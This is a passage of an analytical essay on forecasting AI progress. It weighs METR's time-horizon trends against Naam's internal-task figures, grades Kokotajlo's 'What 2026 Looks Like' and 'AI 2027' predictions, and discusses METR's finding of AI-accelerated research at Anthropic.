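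The models did worse on the new tests of judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff didn't consider any of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing a good research question takes this sort of judgment, so a system could pass the 2,000-hour mark on checkable tasks and still need people to direct its research.

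### Horizons inside the companies

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that the published horizons are badly misleading about real work. He uses figures that OpenAI and Google released about tasks their own staff gave to AI. At 80 percent success, he puts the horizon at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Horizons estimated from benchmark scores are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. By an estimate Naam cites, METR's use of testers who don't know the project could explain a gap of up to tenfold, but not gaps this large.

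The table shows how long the horizon would take to grow from each starting point to a working year at each of METR's two January rates.

| Starting point | Doublings needed | At 89 days each | At 196 days each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours, METR's November tasks | 5.6 | 1.4 years | 3.0 years |
| 16 hours at 50% success | 7.0 | 1.7 years | 3.7 years |
| 10 hours at 50%, after removing cheats (invented example) | 7.6 | 1.9 years | 4.1 years |
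| 3.1 hours at 80% success | 9.3 | 2.3 years | 5.0 years |
| 16 minutes at 80%, work inside OpenAI (Naam) | 12.9 | 3.1 years | 6.9 years |

The starting points in the first and last rows differ 150-fold, but the waiting times differ only about twofold. Naam knows that exponential growth closes such gaps quickly, so he relies more on a second finding. He reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend predicts. If that slower growth continued, the waiting times in the last row would be much too short.

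Four months is a short period, and the tasks probably changed during it, because people give harder work to a better assistant. A staff member who once asked for a simple one-hour job may now ask for a difficult one, so the success rate on one-hour tasks can stay flat while the model improves. METR avoids this problem by giving every model the same tasks, but it has to use tasks that are tidier than real work. Naam's figures are better evidence of how useful the systems are now, while METR's are better evidence of how fast their abilities are growing. An intelligence explosion depends on both, because AI would have to speed up real research.

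### *What 2026 Looks Like*

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, tried to forecast how the whole field of AI would develop rather than extrapolate a single number. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story of 2022 to 2026. For each year, he wrote the most plausible continuation he could think of, taking the earlier years as given. He didn't expect every detail to come true.

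*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) scores the predictions for the first three years:

| Year | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong | Share fully right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 78% |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 44% |
| All | 19 | 9 | 7 | 54% |

The share falls each year, as expected when each year's story builds on the last. The grader scored the predictions in about an hour, mostly by intuition. He thought the technical predictions had done better than those about society, the same pattern Arb found in predictions by Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein.

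Kokotajlo went through the whole story with the editor Clara Collier in early 2026. *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026) recounts his prediction that developers would turn from building bigger models to letting models run longer in "bureaucracies", in which several copies call on one another and check the work. These resemble the agent systems developers now use. He had also written that the age of the AI assistant would begin in 2026. He expected hundreds of millions of people to talk regularly to chatbots by then, and he says the real number is already in the billions.

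He was wrong about several other things. He expected new chip factories to end the chip shortage by 2024, but the shortage got worse. He expected a flood of AI propaganda and an internet split into separate systems for rival political groups. He thinks some of this may have happened unnoticed, but he mostly counts it as a miss. He also thought that agents would come from training language models to play games such as Diplomacy, but developers trained them on mathematics, programming and web research. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* notes that he expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in 2024 and an AI to beat people at Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in 2022.

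Judges can disagree about whether a prediction came true, even when the events are recent. Kokotajlo predicted that nobody would train substantially bigger models in 2024. The 2025 evaluation lists this among his most impressive predictions. Collier counted it as a miss because companies did train some bigger models, and Kokotajlo agreed with her.

The story is still a remarkable forecast. He correctly predicted the order of the main steps (models that predict text, chatbots, models that write notes to themselves, then agents) and roughly when each would come. He says he reasoned from the obvious next uses of the existing technology and got somewhat lucky with the exact years. It is hard to judge how lucky he was, since people remember the story largely because it came true, and nobody has scored a full set of comparable stories from 2021.

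### *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo and his colleagues used the same method for *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. In this scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research and goes from fully automated programming to superintelligence during 2027.

The AI Futures Project graded its own predictions in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) and estimated that the quantities it had forecast moved at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. It had expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, to rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but the score reached 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted.

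The 65 percent figure depends on the averaging method. The forecasters averaged within categories first, because 7 of their 15 predictions concerned computing power. Averaging the individual predictions gives a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent. Progress on METR's 80 percent time horizon was either 1.04 or 0.66 times the predicted pace. The higher figure compares events with a central path from the forecasters' model, and the lower one compares them with the graph they originally published, which contained an error.

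Most of AI 2027's qualitative predictions for 2025 held up. AI agents that could order food or fill in a spreadsheet appeared but struggled to find many users, while programming agents did much better. These successes deserve only modest credit, since the authors admit that some of the descriptions were already true at publication. The scenario was wrong about how close the competition would be. It puts the fictional company OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the authors estimate that the real lead among American companies is two months at most.

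AI 2027 was published 2.7 years before the end of 2027, when its scenario has superintelligence arriving. At 0.65 times the predicted pace, those 2.7 years would become about 4.2, delaying superintelligence to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing and staff, Kokotajlo and his co-authors moved the whole transition to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Their own median dates were later still. In early 2026 Kokotajlo expected fully automated programming in 2029, and his co-author Eli Lifland expected it in the early 2030s.

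Lengthening the timeline makes sense for the years before the explosion, but the same adjustment also lengthened the explosion itself, from about a year to about a year and a half. The pace of growth in revenue and benchmark scores in 2025 is weak evidence of how long an explosion would take, because that depends on how much each generation of AI speeds up work on the next.

Events in 2026 have led to conflicting assessments of the scenario's pace. A path at the scenario's speed is projected to reach an 80 percent horizon of about three working weeks by the end of 2026. The benchmark-based estimate that Naam compares with OpenAI's figure is about nine hours, less than a tenth of that. But the scenario also projects that AI will speed up software research 1.9-fold by the end of the year, and a report on Anthropic suggests that something close to this has happened. The newsletter writer Zvi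 Mowshowitz concludes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that AI research is several months ahead of the scenario.

Both could be right, since a company may speed up its research considerably with agents that handle only short tasks reliably. In that case the scenario overestimated both the horizon agents would reach and the horizon the speed-up requires. Neither result tests its account of 2027. Kokotajlo told Collier that *AI 2027* covers fewer years than his earlier story but more technological change, so it should be harder to get right.

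### A trend that changed

METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, and the resulting report is the best evidence so far of what happens to a trend when AI starts to help with the research behind it. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that progress on Anthropic's own index of capability has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI. Taken at face value, this means that AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

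Caution is warranted because the index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the 80 percent figure. METR is confident that faster growth in computing did not cause the acceleration, but Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of it.

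The forecast depends heavily on what caused the acceleration. The acceleration should fade when spending stops growing so fast if money caused it, but continue if AI did. Both explanations fit the curve so far.

Choosing a different kind of curve doesn't solve the problem. METR compared several with its horizon data up to March 2025, including a hyperbola, which rises ever more steeply and becomes infinite at a definite date. An exponential fitted far better. That is good evidence that no explosion was under way by then, but an exponential would have fitted best whether or not one was going to start in 2026. METR also decided against a logistic curve, which levels off, because its early part looks like an exponential and tiny differences in the data would give very different ceilings. Tiny differences would likewise give very different dates for the start of an explosion, because the growth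 before it can also look exponential.

At the end of 2025, for example, METR's horizons closely matched the central path of the *AI 2027* model, at 1.04 times the predicted pace. That path then curves steeply upwards, and within a year the benchmark-based estimate was far below it. The match in 2025 was no evidence that the curve would steepen on schedule.

People who watch only released models may also notice a change late. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes a line that suddenly becomes about twice as steep around October 2025, in data that include three internal models better than any the public had seen. Zvi notes that someone looking only at public models could still argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. He adds that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had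 expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

METR published its findings in November 2026, thirteen months after the trend sped up. In that time Anthropic, moving at 1.9 times the old pace, had made about as much progress as the old trend would have produced in two years. Someone who extended the old trend in October 2025, even with perfect data and no mistakes, would have been almost a year behind by November 2026.
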